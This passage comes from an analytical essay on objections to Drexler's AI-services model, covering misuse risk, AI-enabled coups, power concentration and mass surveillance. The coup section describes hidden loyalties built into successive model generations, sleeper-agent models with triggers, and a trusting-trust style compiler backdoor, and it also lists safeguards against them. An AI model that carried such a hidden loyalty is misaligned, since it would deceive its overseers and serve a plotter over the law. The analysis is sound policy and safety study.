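Drexler seems to expect some restriction on access. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Shah's summary of Drexler's report, read Drexler as saying that senior decision makers would have planning services powerful enough to produce dangerously broad plans, and would probably limit who else could use them. McCluskey noted that this assumes relatively responsible organisations will develop such services well before anyone else does. He found the assumption plausible but thought it one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

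### How much misuse would cancel the gain

People could misuse agents too, so it is not enough to show that misuse remains in a world of services. For the objection to hold, services would have to make misuse more likely, and by enough to outweigh the takeovers they prevent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without services there is a 20% chance that AI takes over, and that if it doesn't, there is a 10% chance that people use AI to cause a catastrophe of similar size. The total risk is 20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%, or 28%. Now suppose that services cut the chance of an AI takeover to 2% and leave the 10% unchanged. The total risk falls to 2% plus a tenth of the remaining 98%, or 11.8%.

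In this example, services lower the risk of takeover by 18 percentage points but raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by 1.8, from 8% to 9.8%, because misuse can still happen when a takeover is avoided. For the total risk to return to 28%, the chance of misuse in a world without a takeover would have to rise from 10% to about 26.5%.

If *t* is the chance of takeover and *m* is the chance of misuse if there is no takeover, the chance of either is *t* + (1 − *t*) × *m*. The table applies this formula to three sets of invented starting figures, assuming in each case that services cut the chance of takeover to 2%.

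| Takeover without services | Misuse otherwise | Total without services | Total with services, misuse unchanged | Misuse at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 28% | 11.8% | 26.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| 20% | 30% | 44% | 31.4% | 42.9% |

The objection is much stronger in the second row. Someone who thinks an AI takeover was never very likely should be reluctant to accept even a small increase in misuse to prevent one, while someone who fears a takeover more than anything can accept a much larger increase. The threshold also depends on how bad each outcome would be. If a typical misuse catastrophe were half as bad as a takeover, perhaps because the survivors could rebuild, the threshold in the first row would rise from 26.5% to about 45%.

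Obedience alone probably would not make services easier to misuse than agents, since people would also make agents obedient. Reliability could more plausibly increase misuse, because a plan with many steps fails if any step fails, and reliable services would let attackers attempt longer plans. They would also help defenders, so the result depends on whether defence can keep up with attack.

The size of such help is hard to establish without a comparison. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* insists that anyone who claims AI has made people more dangerous must say what those people could have done without it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe two 2024 trials that made this comparison for biological attacks. Some participants had only the internet and others also had a language model, and neither trial found a significant difference in how workable their plans were. Both trials used models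 far weaker than today's. By 2025, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung could cite newer evidence from AI companies that the companies' models gave some help.

Wide availability seems the most likely way to reach the threshold. Suppose the 10% chance of misuse comes from people who are able and willing to cause a catastrophe, acting independently and each with the same small chance of success. If the number of such people doubles, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 19%. If it triples, the chance is about 27%, which is enough to cancel the whole gain in the first row. Tripling would be a modest increase for a technology that sells expert skills to anyone. However, most people who would like to cause a catastrophe cannot yet get the materials or the laboratory, and buying expert skills doesn't give them either.

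Restricting access to AI services would leave fewer people able to misuse them, but it would also concentrate power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), which lists catastrophic misuse among the main ways AI could lead to disaster, raises this concern about reserving advanced AI for "the blessed few." The essay accepts restrictions for safety but argues that they should address specific, measurable risks.

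Nobody knows the correct figures for the table, and the people who argue about them mostly aren't disagreeing about moral values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down opinions about AI from a large set of podcast interviews into their premises. On existential risk, the speakers differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agreed about what AI could do at the time, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

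LeCun is optimistic partly because he believes breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, so no one will keep a decisive advantage for long. But breakthroughs that spread quickly will also reach more people who might use them to do harm.

### What Drexler's report was arguing against

Drexler's report offers little help with these estimates. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander (2019) observed that Drexler worried more about misuse than about rogue services but wrote little about it. As Alexander read him, Drexler hoped that the usual processes, or well-meaning people with their own superintelligent services, would deal with misuse. Alexander jokingly compared the second hope to the American argument that a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun.

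This objection is a little unfair to Drexler, whose sketch of security services has some substance. But he wrote it mainly with rogue agents in mind. In the thread beneath the summary of Drexler's report, Shah granted that people might try to take over the world with services alone and that "maybe that could succeed". He thought Drexler was arguing there only against accidents with AGI agents, not against malicious uses of AI.

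Dai replied that if AGI agents would be hardly more capable than a collection of services, Drexler could simply have explained how police forces and armies would handle human adversaries who had services, and then said that the same methods would work against an agent. Drexler had instead discussed agents separately and at length, and that discussion relied on a period of preparation that Dai thought Drexler had not justified. The explanation Dai asked for would have been the most direct answer to the objection about misuse.

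### Well-meaning people who go wrong

Dai complained that misuse is too narrow a frame because he was concerned about what he called "human safety problems". He had raised them with Drexler before the report came out, and Drexler had replied that they were critically important. Dai was disappointed that the finished report gave them only three short paragraphs.

Machine learning systems that perform well on examples like those in their training can fail badly on unfamiliar ones. Dai thinks human judgment may have the same weakness. People formed their values in a narrow range of circumstances, and AI could take them far outside it within a few years. It could give them great power before they had learned to use it well, or tempt them with pleasures they were unprepared for. It could also, while trying to help, offer them moral arguments that were extremely persuasive but wrong. A government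 with the best intentions could then do something terrible, even if its AI services worked perfectly.

AI companions are a mild example of how hard it can be to tell whether this has happened. Koçak and colleagues compared the views of Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, with those of the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman did not dispute Kuyda's figures showing that the companions made people less lonely, but he questioned whether relief from an artificial partner was the benefit anyone had wanted to measure. If a society relieved its loneliness this way and came to regret it, nobody would have misused anything.

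Alexander reports a related concern from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. AI services may be better at goals that are easy to measure, such as getting people to click on a website, than at vague ones, such as giving them real value. If so, a company that wants clicks will gain more from AI than a person who wants to live well. Alexander thought this was in the spirit of Drexler's concerns, although Drexler had not discussed it.

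Aligning each service separately would not solve such problems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective, and that even an aligned collective can produce bad results once it interacts with people and institutions. The calculation above leaves all of this out. In its first example, services cut the total risk to 11.8%. If the world that escaped both takeover and misuse then had an 18% chance of a catastrophic but well-meant error, the total would be back at about 28%. (Aligned agents could lead people into the same errors, so only the part that services added would count against them.)

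Shah replied that services made him more optimistic about these problems, provided that people recognised them. Developers in Drexler's world would already rely on services for testing and monitoring, and adding others to consider how disruptive a new technology would be, how uncertain human values are, or what blind spots people have seemed fairly easy to him. He asked Dai for a list of services that would help.

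Dai asked instead how anyone would build them. A service could not learn to predict how disruptive a technology would be from past cases alone, which are few and may be a poor guide to new technologies in a new kind of society. A general-purpose reasoner might manage it. But by the time one existed, AI would already have created many of the dangerous technologies, and the reasoner might have replaced many of the separate services too. Shah admitted that he couldn't say how to build such services. His confidence came from the trend of AI performing more and more complex tasks, and from the hope that systems could answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones.

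A similar disagreement appears in *some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic ai*. One side expects powerful narrow AI to improve humanity's ability to steer its future in many ways. The other accepts this but argues that human reasoning, until now almost the only kind that steers the future, will lose influence to automated reasoning even if people benefit enormously in the process.

Dai found Shah's picture of questions and subquestions sensible and restated the worry in those terms. Services that answer hard questions depend on services that answer easier ones, so the easier ones come first. The services most needed for safety, such as those that would help people judge what they ought to want, may be among the last to arrive, or may never arrive. It would be hard to keep people from using the simpler services in the meantime, including those that make dangerous inventions possible.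 Shah agreed, and said he didn't think anyone was arguing otherwise. This is a large concession, because his hope that further services will help depends on those services arriving before people need them.

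## The objection that services concentrate power in those who direct them

Someone has to decide who may use the strongest services, and whoever decides will presumably keep access. Rules that keep dangerous planning services away from criminals would therefore still let presidents, generals and company heads use them. These people already direct large organisations, and the worry is that with such services they would no longer need the people inside those organisations.

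### Rulers need people who can refuse

Every ruler depends on soldiers to carry out orders, officials to collect taxes, and workers to produce something to tax. Any of them can refuse, warn the intended victims, or do the job badly on purpose. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

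This check often fails. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese government imprisoned him and sent other units. But the government still had to find units whose commanders would obey, and a government with an army of drones and robots wouldn't have to.

Suppose a plot needs 200 officers, and each is 98% likely to go along and keep quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all 200 do so is about 2%. If AI services take over the work of 180 of them, the plotters need only the other 20, and the chance rises to about 67%. These numbers are invented and the calculation is simplified, since real coups can survive a few refusals and officers watch one another before they choose a side. Still, replacing most of the people could make a plot far safer for its leaders, even if they couldn't replace everyone.

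The services in this example can each complete a bounded task without wanting power. A drone flies to a place and fires on whoever is there, and another service searches people's messages and lists the government's critics.

### How AI could help someone seize a country

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, give the fullest account of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They identify three things that would raise the risk: AI that is loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most dangerous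 capabilities. Of these, only hidden loyalties would work much better with an agent than with bounded services.

The simplest case is AI that is loyal to one leader. A head of state could press for military AI systems that obey the leader over the law. Armed forces would be wary of fully autonomous weapons, but fear of a foreign rival could lead them to adopt the weapons quickly. The leader might not need to control many of these systems. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for some coups, when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. They also describe a slower route, in which loyal AI in the civil service helps an elected leader watch opponents, censor critics and remove the limits on the leader's power. Strikes and civil disobedience would do little to stop either kind of coup if AI could replace the strikers.

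Loyalty in a bounded service can simply be a setting that determines whose orders it accepts, without any feelings about a master. A plotter might well prefer services for this reason, since human guards can change sides and an AGI agent might have aims of its own. Once a ruler had replaced people with such agents, nobody would be left to check them, so the coup could end with the agents in charge. Services without aims would remove that danger, and with it one reason for a cautious plotter not to attempt a coup.

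An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve the law or its customers but secretly serves someone else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about hidden loyalties to the heads of AI companies. A chief executive who had replaced the staff with loyal AI could tell it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into the generation after them, and the compromised systems could eventually be running an army. Davidson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until some trigger appears.

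In its full form, this does need something like an agent, because the system would have to keep its secret purpose through years of varied work, recognise when someone was testing it, and judge when to act. But a cruder form works with very simple software. In the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the programmer Ken Thompson described how to corrupt a compiler, the program that translates code written by people into instructions for a machine. Thompson's compiler would insert a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. It would also insert the same corruption into every new version of itself, and nobody could find the corruption by reading the source code of either program.

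A compiler's task is as bounded as a translator's. In the services model, the services that build other services are like compilers, and their owner could corrupt them in much the same way. However, the crude form requires more of the plotter, who has to choose the trigger in advance and send it later. Drexler also separates building a system from testing it, so a testing service from another supplier might catch what the builder had inserted, though it probably wouldn't if the same executive controlled both services.

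Exclusive access to AI services could concentrate power even without an AI agent. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a few executives or officials might keep the strongest capabilities to themselves, citing security. They could then develop weapons without engineers who might talk to the press, or hack into the army's existing robots. Designing a weapon and finding a way into a network are both bounded tasks, so services could do them.

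A coup doesn't require a lead over the rest of the world. In the earlier example of ten states with equal hacking ability, none could dominate the other nine, but that balance doesn't protect their citizens from their own governments. A president whose services are no better than any foreign rival's may still have much better ones than the country's courts, newspapers and opposition parties. Drexler remarks that a world takeover would have to include overthrowing the government of China, but that difficulty doesn't hinder someone who already runs that government and only wants to stay in power.

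### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to adopt rules under which their models refuse to help with a coup. They also want outside experts to examine models, training data and training code for signs of hidden loyalties. They want each company's security to be strict enough to stop its own executives from accessing a model without safeguards. Finally, they want companies to share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole use of them.

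Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to forbid any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. They also advise against merging AI development into one national project unless some other danger makes it necessary. Legislatures would need their own technical experts, since otherwise they would depend on the executive to tell them what its systems could do.

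Bounded services should make some of these measures easier. If separate services choose targets, plan routes and release weapons, designers can naturally require a second person's approval at each handover. One official could control the targeting service and another the weapons, and a court could hold a key that both needed. Designers could put similar checks on an agent, but the checks would have to interrupt a system that could do the whole job by itself.

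The people who would have to adopt these safeguards are often the ones the safeguards would restrain. Davidson and colleagues reply that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to stage a coup, so even powerful leaders have reason to want protection from the others. This is a good argument for acting early, but it gets weaker as leaders learn who will be in that position. For example, a president who expects to stay in office has much less reason to adopt safeguards than one who must leave in two years and would be binding a successor.

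### Rule by those with the highest permissions

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an online discussion of the report, a critic who had watched Drexler's 2018 talk raised a concern beyond misuse, that services would subject the world completely to human will, and specifically to the will of a select few, because fewer people hold each higher level of permission. If only a handful had the full range of services, they would form a technological oligarchy. They might use the services to make themselves immortal, and nobody could remove them unless they allowed it.

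The point about permissions matches how organisations already run their software. A typical company system has ordinary users, fewer administrators, and perhaps two or three people who can change anything, including who counts as an administrator. This seldom matters outside the company, because the system isn't used to command an army or collect taxes. In a country run by services, people with that level of access would have more power than most ministers, even though they might not have been elected.

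The critic thought that giving everyone the full range of services would prevent an oligarchy but would also give those services to any terrorist, so the world would need protective systems everywhere. The critic expected that these systems would have to make decisions on their own, which would make them AGI. The critic also saw a service's refusal to follow its owner's orders as a sign of an underlying agent, and concluded that the only good option might be not to develop strong AI at all.

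This objection overlooks that a service can refuse some requests without having goals of its own, as a bank's payment system does when it refuses to send money that isn't in the account. There are also many arrangements between full access for everyone and full access for a few. Ministers, judges and mayors have wide but different powers, and people could divide permissions over services in the same way.

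The claim about removal is much harder to answer. Past oligarchs needed other people, grew old, and left heirs who quarrelled. If services replaced those people and medicine ended ageing, a bad division of permissions could last for a very long time, so it would matter a great deal who held the permissions at the start.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) sees the same danger in AGI. In *Keep the Future Human*, he warns that AGI could move much of social and economic life into systems run by a handful of giant companies, which might take over governments or fall under their control. He thinks companies and countries are racing to build AGI because each expects to gain power from it, but that they are mistaken because AGI would absorb power rather than grant it. He proposes that they instead build "Tool AI", systems that may be very capable but never combine high autonomy, broad generality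 and superhuman intelligence.

But if Aguirre is right that tools would stay under human control, the racers would be right to expect power from tools, because a tool that reliably does what its owner wants gives the owner power. The better his proposal or Drexler's works, the more useful these systems will be to anyone who wants to rule.

### Income that does not come from work

People with little say in government can still have power if others need their work. Dockers, for example, can close a port because ships can't unload without them. As work is automated, this bargaining power could last a long time, at least for some workers, and then fall suddenly. If machines did the work of 950 out of 1,000 dockers, the remaining 50 might still be able to close the port, and each would have a stronger position than before. They would lose that power only when machines could do their jobs too.

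Taxation would also change. Suppose a country has an income of 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to profits, and the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. It collects 18 from wages and 6 from profits, or 24 in all. If AI services double the country's income to 200, but wages fall to 40 while profits rise to 160, the government collects 12 from wages and 24 from profits at the same rates. Its revenue rises by half, to 36, but its share of the country's income falls from 24% to 18%.

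The government could restore its share by raising the tax on profits from 15% to 22.5%. But profits now supply two-thirds of its revenue, up from a quarter. If a few companies earn most of those profits, the government has to be careful not to offend them, while it can offend a great many workers with less risk to its revenue.

A government could also own the services and live on the income from them, as some governments live on oil. Many political scientists think oil has helped to keep several countries undemocratic, partly because their rulers don't need to ask citizens for much tax. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, police and army, and a government with superintelligent AI services might not need its citizens for this work.

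*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, makes a similar argument. Cheap AI labour, including AI entrepreneurs, would remove a major pressure on states to serve their citizens, although established democracies might continue to do so for a while. There would probably be less redistribution than now. If the economy were rich enough, the poor might still live in luxury on a tiny amount of redistribution and some private charity. But the essay also raises the prospect of a few immortal trillionaires controlling nearly everything else forever.

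People can live comfortably and still have no power. A worker can threaten to stop working, but someone who lives on a government grant has nothing to withhold. They might still have a vote, but its effect would depend on whether the people who directed the state's services accepted the result.

There is some evidence that American workers are already getting a smaller share of what the economy produces. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the economy's total income, in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

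A separate official measure of labour's share also reached a record low, 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The two measures differ, so the three-point gap between them is not a fall from one quarter to the next. The journalist Rebecca Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers* that the Bureau's measure goes back to 1947 and was still 63.9% at the start of 2000.

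Neither figure can show that AI is the cause. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers a November speech in which the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said that labour's share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and had begun to fall in 2001. That was about two decades before the current AI boom. AI may have added to the decline since then, but a single percentage for the whole economy can't separate its effect from those of trade, weaker unions or companies with few competitors.

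A falling share doesn't mean falling pay either. International Business Times attributes the drop mainly to profits, which have grown much faster than pay. Nor does it mean that employers can do without workers. The same outlet reported that weekly jobless claims had dropped to their lowest in decades, which would be unlikely if employers were replacing workers on a large scale. The share also doesn't show who receives the profits, some of which go to workers' pension funds. A long strike at a heavily automated company would be a better test of bargaining power, because it would show whether the company could operate without the strikers.

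### What could keep power divided

One reply is that many companies will compete to provide services. If ten of them sell equally good services, none can extort a country, and a customer who distrusts one can switch to another. Drexler gave some technical support for this in 2019, when he argued that existing supercomputers already had roughly the raw computing power of a human brain, in which case many organisations might be able to build advanced AI. But Aguirre says companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, which suggests that competing at the frontier costs more than Drexler's argument implies.

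Competition among sellers also does little to restrain a powerful buyer. A government that bought drones from ten manufacturers could still put them all under one commander. Davidson and colleagues are right to pair multiple suppliers with a limit on how much any one person can command.

Power is safer when different people control things that are useless without one another. A drone army needs chips, electricity, factories, explosives and communications as well as planning services. Suppose a plotter approaches five suppliers, each of which independently has a 50% chance of refusing. The plotter has about a 97% chance of success if all five sell the same thing, since only one has to agree, but about a 3% chance if they sell five different things and the plotter needs them all.

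This is probably the best structural protection available, but it isn't permanent. A government can seize a power station, and a single threat may make several suppliers agree at once. Comprehensive services could also design a replacement for whatever was missing, although a new chip factory takes years to build. A supplier with an effective veto may also become too powerful itself. For example, Aguirre proposes enforcing limits on AI through the handful of companies that make its specialised hardware, which would give whoever controlled those companies a great deal of power over everyone else's AI.

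Services could also help people to monitor those in power. Aguirre expects AI tools to improve democratic processes and to help people govern AI itself. A legislature with a small staff could have a service read every military contract, and a court could have one check the full record of orders given to the army's drones. This would help because governments can now hide a good deal by producing more paper than anyone has time to read. Alexander thought Drexler was relying on well-meaning people with their own services, and these people could include auditors and judges. But they would need access to the records, and someone would have to act on what they found.

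Aguirre also argues that people can govern the risks of Tool AI, mostly through states and laws, as they govern those of other powerful technologies. He points out that governments have already set limits on nuclear technology and human bioengineering. He would add strict legal liability for the most dangerous AI systems, heavier regulation for more capable ones, and public and non-profit AI development. These are sensible ways to restrain a company, which has offices, bank accounts and executives that the authorities can reach.

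They are much weaker against the leaders of the state. Law binds those leaders today partly because officials, police and soldiers may refuse plainly illegal orders. If services replace those people and obey every order, the law will be unchanged but nobody will be able to enforce it against the leaders. To keep its leaders bound by law, a country would have to build the limits into its services before using them to replace those people.

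## The objection that making such a world secure requires mass surveillance

A country that had bound its leaders in this way would still have to prevent misuse by everyone else. If strong AI services are cheap, any of several billion people might use them to do catastrophic harm, and a government that wants to stop every attempt needs to know what all those people are doing.

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, made this objection to Drexler's report in 2022. Most of the report is technical argument about what AI could do, and the future it describes sounds tame, with much the same governments and people living much as they do now. Steiner argued that it would take a great deal of force to keep the world so ordinary:

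1. As technology improves, people need less and less skill to do catastrophic harm, and someone with free use of superintelligent services would need very little.
2. A stable world would therefore have to stop people from building AI as they please, and from using superintelligent services without a filter.
3. Nobody can reliably enforce such limits on everyone without watching and controlling everyone.
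4. The people who hold power now would be the ones to get the services, and they would use them to keep things as they are.

Steiner concluded that a world that successfully adapts to superintelligent services would be a totalitarian police state, though still better than extinction. Steiner thought the public might resist, but that future elites would have the technology to overcome that resistance. Steiner was less sure that elites would act in time, since their efforts so far looked feeble.

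A reader asked why mass surveillance was a problem for AI services specifically, when any system that stops people from building a rogue AGI seems to require it. Steiner agreed that the problem was not very specific to AI services, but said the implication had not been obvious beforehand. The reader was right that other proposals share the problem. For example, Aguirre's plan in *Keep the Future Human* to build tools instead of AGI would also need someone to find the people who built AGI anyway.

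Steiner may have conceded slightly too much, because bounded services do make one kind of monitoring harder. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a criminal who uses AI to collect details about a company's staff, pick a target and write an email that tricks the target into giving up a password. None of these tasks is malicious by itself, and their purpose is visible only in the criminal's own program, which joins them together. In Drexler's world, most work would be split into separate tasks like these. To catch the criminal, somebody would have to connect each customer's requests across many services, and keeping such records on every customer is already a form of mass surveillance.

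### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Steiner's argument draws on Bostrom, who set out the case for such surveillance much more fully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom imagines physicists in the 1930s discovering how to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but this was luck, and humanity might not be so lucky with some later invention.

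Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing even crimes that nearly everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

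He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Illustration | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops attacks before they happen |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive weapons | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first survive | Global governance |
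| 2b | Many people each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | A climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours | Global governance, sometimes with stronger policing |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people use it | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution by whoever gets there first |

Steiner's argument mainly concerns Type 1. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which in a world of eight billion would be more than 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy a city and tried to, the world would lose 80 cities even if the police stopped 99% of them, and eight if they stopped 99.9%. If a single attacker could release a germ that killed billions, stopping 99.9% would not be enough.

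Changing people's motives would not help much either. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands. With 8,000 potential attackers, removing half would save civilisation only if destroying it took more than 4,000.

He therefore considers policing that could stop nearly everyone. In his most extreme example, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record all day. AI systems interpret the recording in real time and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who can demand an explanation or send a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts, and other people and AI systems check the officers for abuse. Covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

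Such a system would also accuse innocent people. Bostrom expects that if attacks had already ruined a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

A germ from a single country that refused to watch its citizens could kill people everywhere. Bostrom argues that other states could fairly complain even if the country had refused out of respect for privacy, and that only strong global governance could compel it to watch them. Global governance would also address the danger of a nuclear first strike. Surveillance at home might make that danger worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

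Bostrom presents this as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against other considerations, and does not recommend all of it outright. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. If a bad ideology captured a world government, people might never get to try an alternative. In practice he would start with narrower measures, such as background checks in some biological laboratories. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it at home.

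But Bostrom doubts that the world can wait for a clear threat before building the larger surveillance system. A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, and the system would take years to build. A state could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, which he concedes would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if the wrong people controlled it. Bostrom thinks the risk might still be worth taking, partly because starting carefully in calm times could forestall a worse project begun in a panic.

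Steiner's argument is bolder than Bostrom's, because it assumes that the dangerous inventions will come. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) calls them "recipes for ruin": simple, cheap instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover some eventually if present institutions continue, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner, even if it were perfectly obedient. He does not argue for this in detail, because he thinks the argument would be much longer than the rest of his essay, and he suspects that people's intuitions about it differ with their training.

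Nielsen also points out that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on what else exists. A germ that would devastate one population might not harm another that is already immune. Steiner's premise that destruction keeps getting easier is therefore partly a claim about defence. If defences improve quickly enough, governments will have less reason to watch everyone. If they don't, the objection is strong, and three replies to it are worth examining.

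### Watching what people could build

Drexler's own security programme includes surveillance, but it would monitor what people could physically do rather than what they intend. He expects good design to keep interventions mild.

This works best when weapons need rare materials or large factories. Inspectors can count centrifuges for enriching uranium without reading private communications. It would fail completely in Bostrom's story about glass, metal and batteries, where every household has the means to destroy a city. An honest estimate of the harm each could do would be the same for every household, so the only way to identify the dangerous ones would be to watch what they did.

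Biology might fall somewhere between these cases. If any small laboratory could make a deadly germ, watching physical capabilities would mean looking inside every small laboratory, and perhaps garages and kitchens. If only a few companies made DNA to order, the dangerous equipment would be rare again and easier to watch. So Drexler's reply depends on whether the world can keep some necessary ingredient scarce.

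The reply also depends on who receives the measurements. An estimate of how many drones a group could build would help a security service stop an attack, but it would equally help a dictator crush a rebellion. He wouldn't need to know what the rebels think if he could make sure of defeating whatever they build. Drexler calls for impartial security services, but measuring capabilities doesn't make them impartial.

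### Showing that a rule is kept

Another reply is that surveillance can be designed to limit what the watchers learn. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this "structured transparency" in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. One of their examples is a dog that sniffs luggage for bombs. The dog can show that a passenger isn't carrying explosives without revealing anything about the medicines or letters in the bag. Searching the bag by hand would also find explosives, but the searcher would see everything else in it.

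More generally, structured transparency means enforcing rules about who can know what, when, and what they can do with it. Trask and colleagues divide this into five parts, all of which apply to the dog. The handler must not see into the bag (input privacy) or be able to work out its other contents from the dog's reaction (output privacy). The airline needs to know that the dog sniffed the right bag (input verification) and that it reacts properly to explosives (output verification). Somebody has to decide which smells to train the dog on and who may change them (flow governance).

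This last part matters most if the government is the threat. A government could retrain the dog to find banknotes and use it to catch people fleeing the country with their savings, and passengers in the queue would see no difference.

Drexler applied the idea to hijackings, bombings and bioterrorism in *Security without Dystopia* (2024). AI systems inside a secure boundary would read rich sources of information and follow any clue, but could report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could then ask a limited number of questions, each tied to a case. Strong evidence would unlock more information, much as it can persuade a court to issue a subpoena. The most sensitive steps would need approval from several people, each holding a separate key.

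Suppose investigators in a country of 50 million could look into at most 1,000 people a year. They would need 50,000 years to cover everyone, so the limit rules out mass surveillance by the investigators. But 1,000 is enough to include the members of parliament, the senior judges and the editors of the main newspapers. Drexler would also filter out improper questions, but the government's opponents would then depend on whoever writes the filter for protection.

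Separate keys give better protection, but they can block genuine emergency requests. Suppose five keyholders decide independently, and each is 90% likely to approve a genuine emergency request and 20% likely to approve an abusive one. If all five must agree, almost no abusive requests succeed, but only 59% of genuine ones do. If any three are enough, 99% of genuine requests succeed, and so do about 6% of abusive ones. If the president appoints all five, their decisions are no longer independent and these figures don't apply.

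An AI company that forbids certain uses of its models is something like a keyholder, but only if the government can't buy from another company. According to Stanford HAI's *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War*, the US government reportedly excluded Anthropic from contracts during a dispute over limits on its use of the company's AI, including for domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then contracted with OpenAI.

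An overseer who checks the watchers by looking at everything they see could abuse that information too. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. Cryptography offers a partial solution because it can let one party run a calculation on data hidden from it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) notes that this could let small actors audit such data. For example, a civil liberties group could confirm that the police had asked only 1,000 questions without learning whom they had asked about.

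This is better than trusting the police, but an audit only reveals an abuse, and someone else has to be able to stop it. The AI systems in Drexler's example also read a great deal about everybody, and the limits are mainly on what they disclose. A ruler who could remove those limits would have much of Bostrom's turnkey system ready to use. Bostrom suggests structured transparency as a safeguard and thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to surveillance that works well and is "somewhat resistant" to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. Drexler acknowledges that large systems of this kind would be complex, could fail in more ways and would have to earn trust.

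Structured transparency has a better record between states. Drexler's examples include agreements under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites within strict limits and left their silos visible to satellites. Each side could check the other's compliance and refuse further inspections if the other cheated. Citizens usually can't do the same with their own government, so a country that adopts such a system needs courts or other institutions that can switch it off against the government's wishes.

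### Making attacks survivable

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the damage from attacks than limit who has AI. They call this resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that people can better contain it. They would guard against the password thief by improving the filters that catch suspicious emails and the browsers that block fake websites, and against biological weapons by checking orders for dangerous materials. Most of these defences work whether or not the attacker used AI.

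They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences to build powerful AI and bans on open-weight models. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so they expect that effective restrictions would require "increasingly draconian measures". Steiner largely agrees with them about what restriction leads to, but they see this as a reason to rely on something other than restriction.

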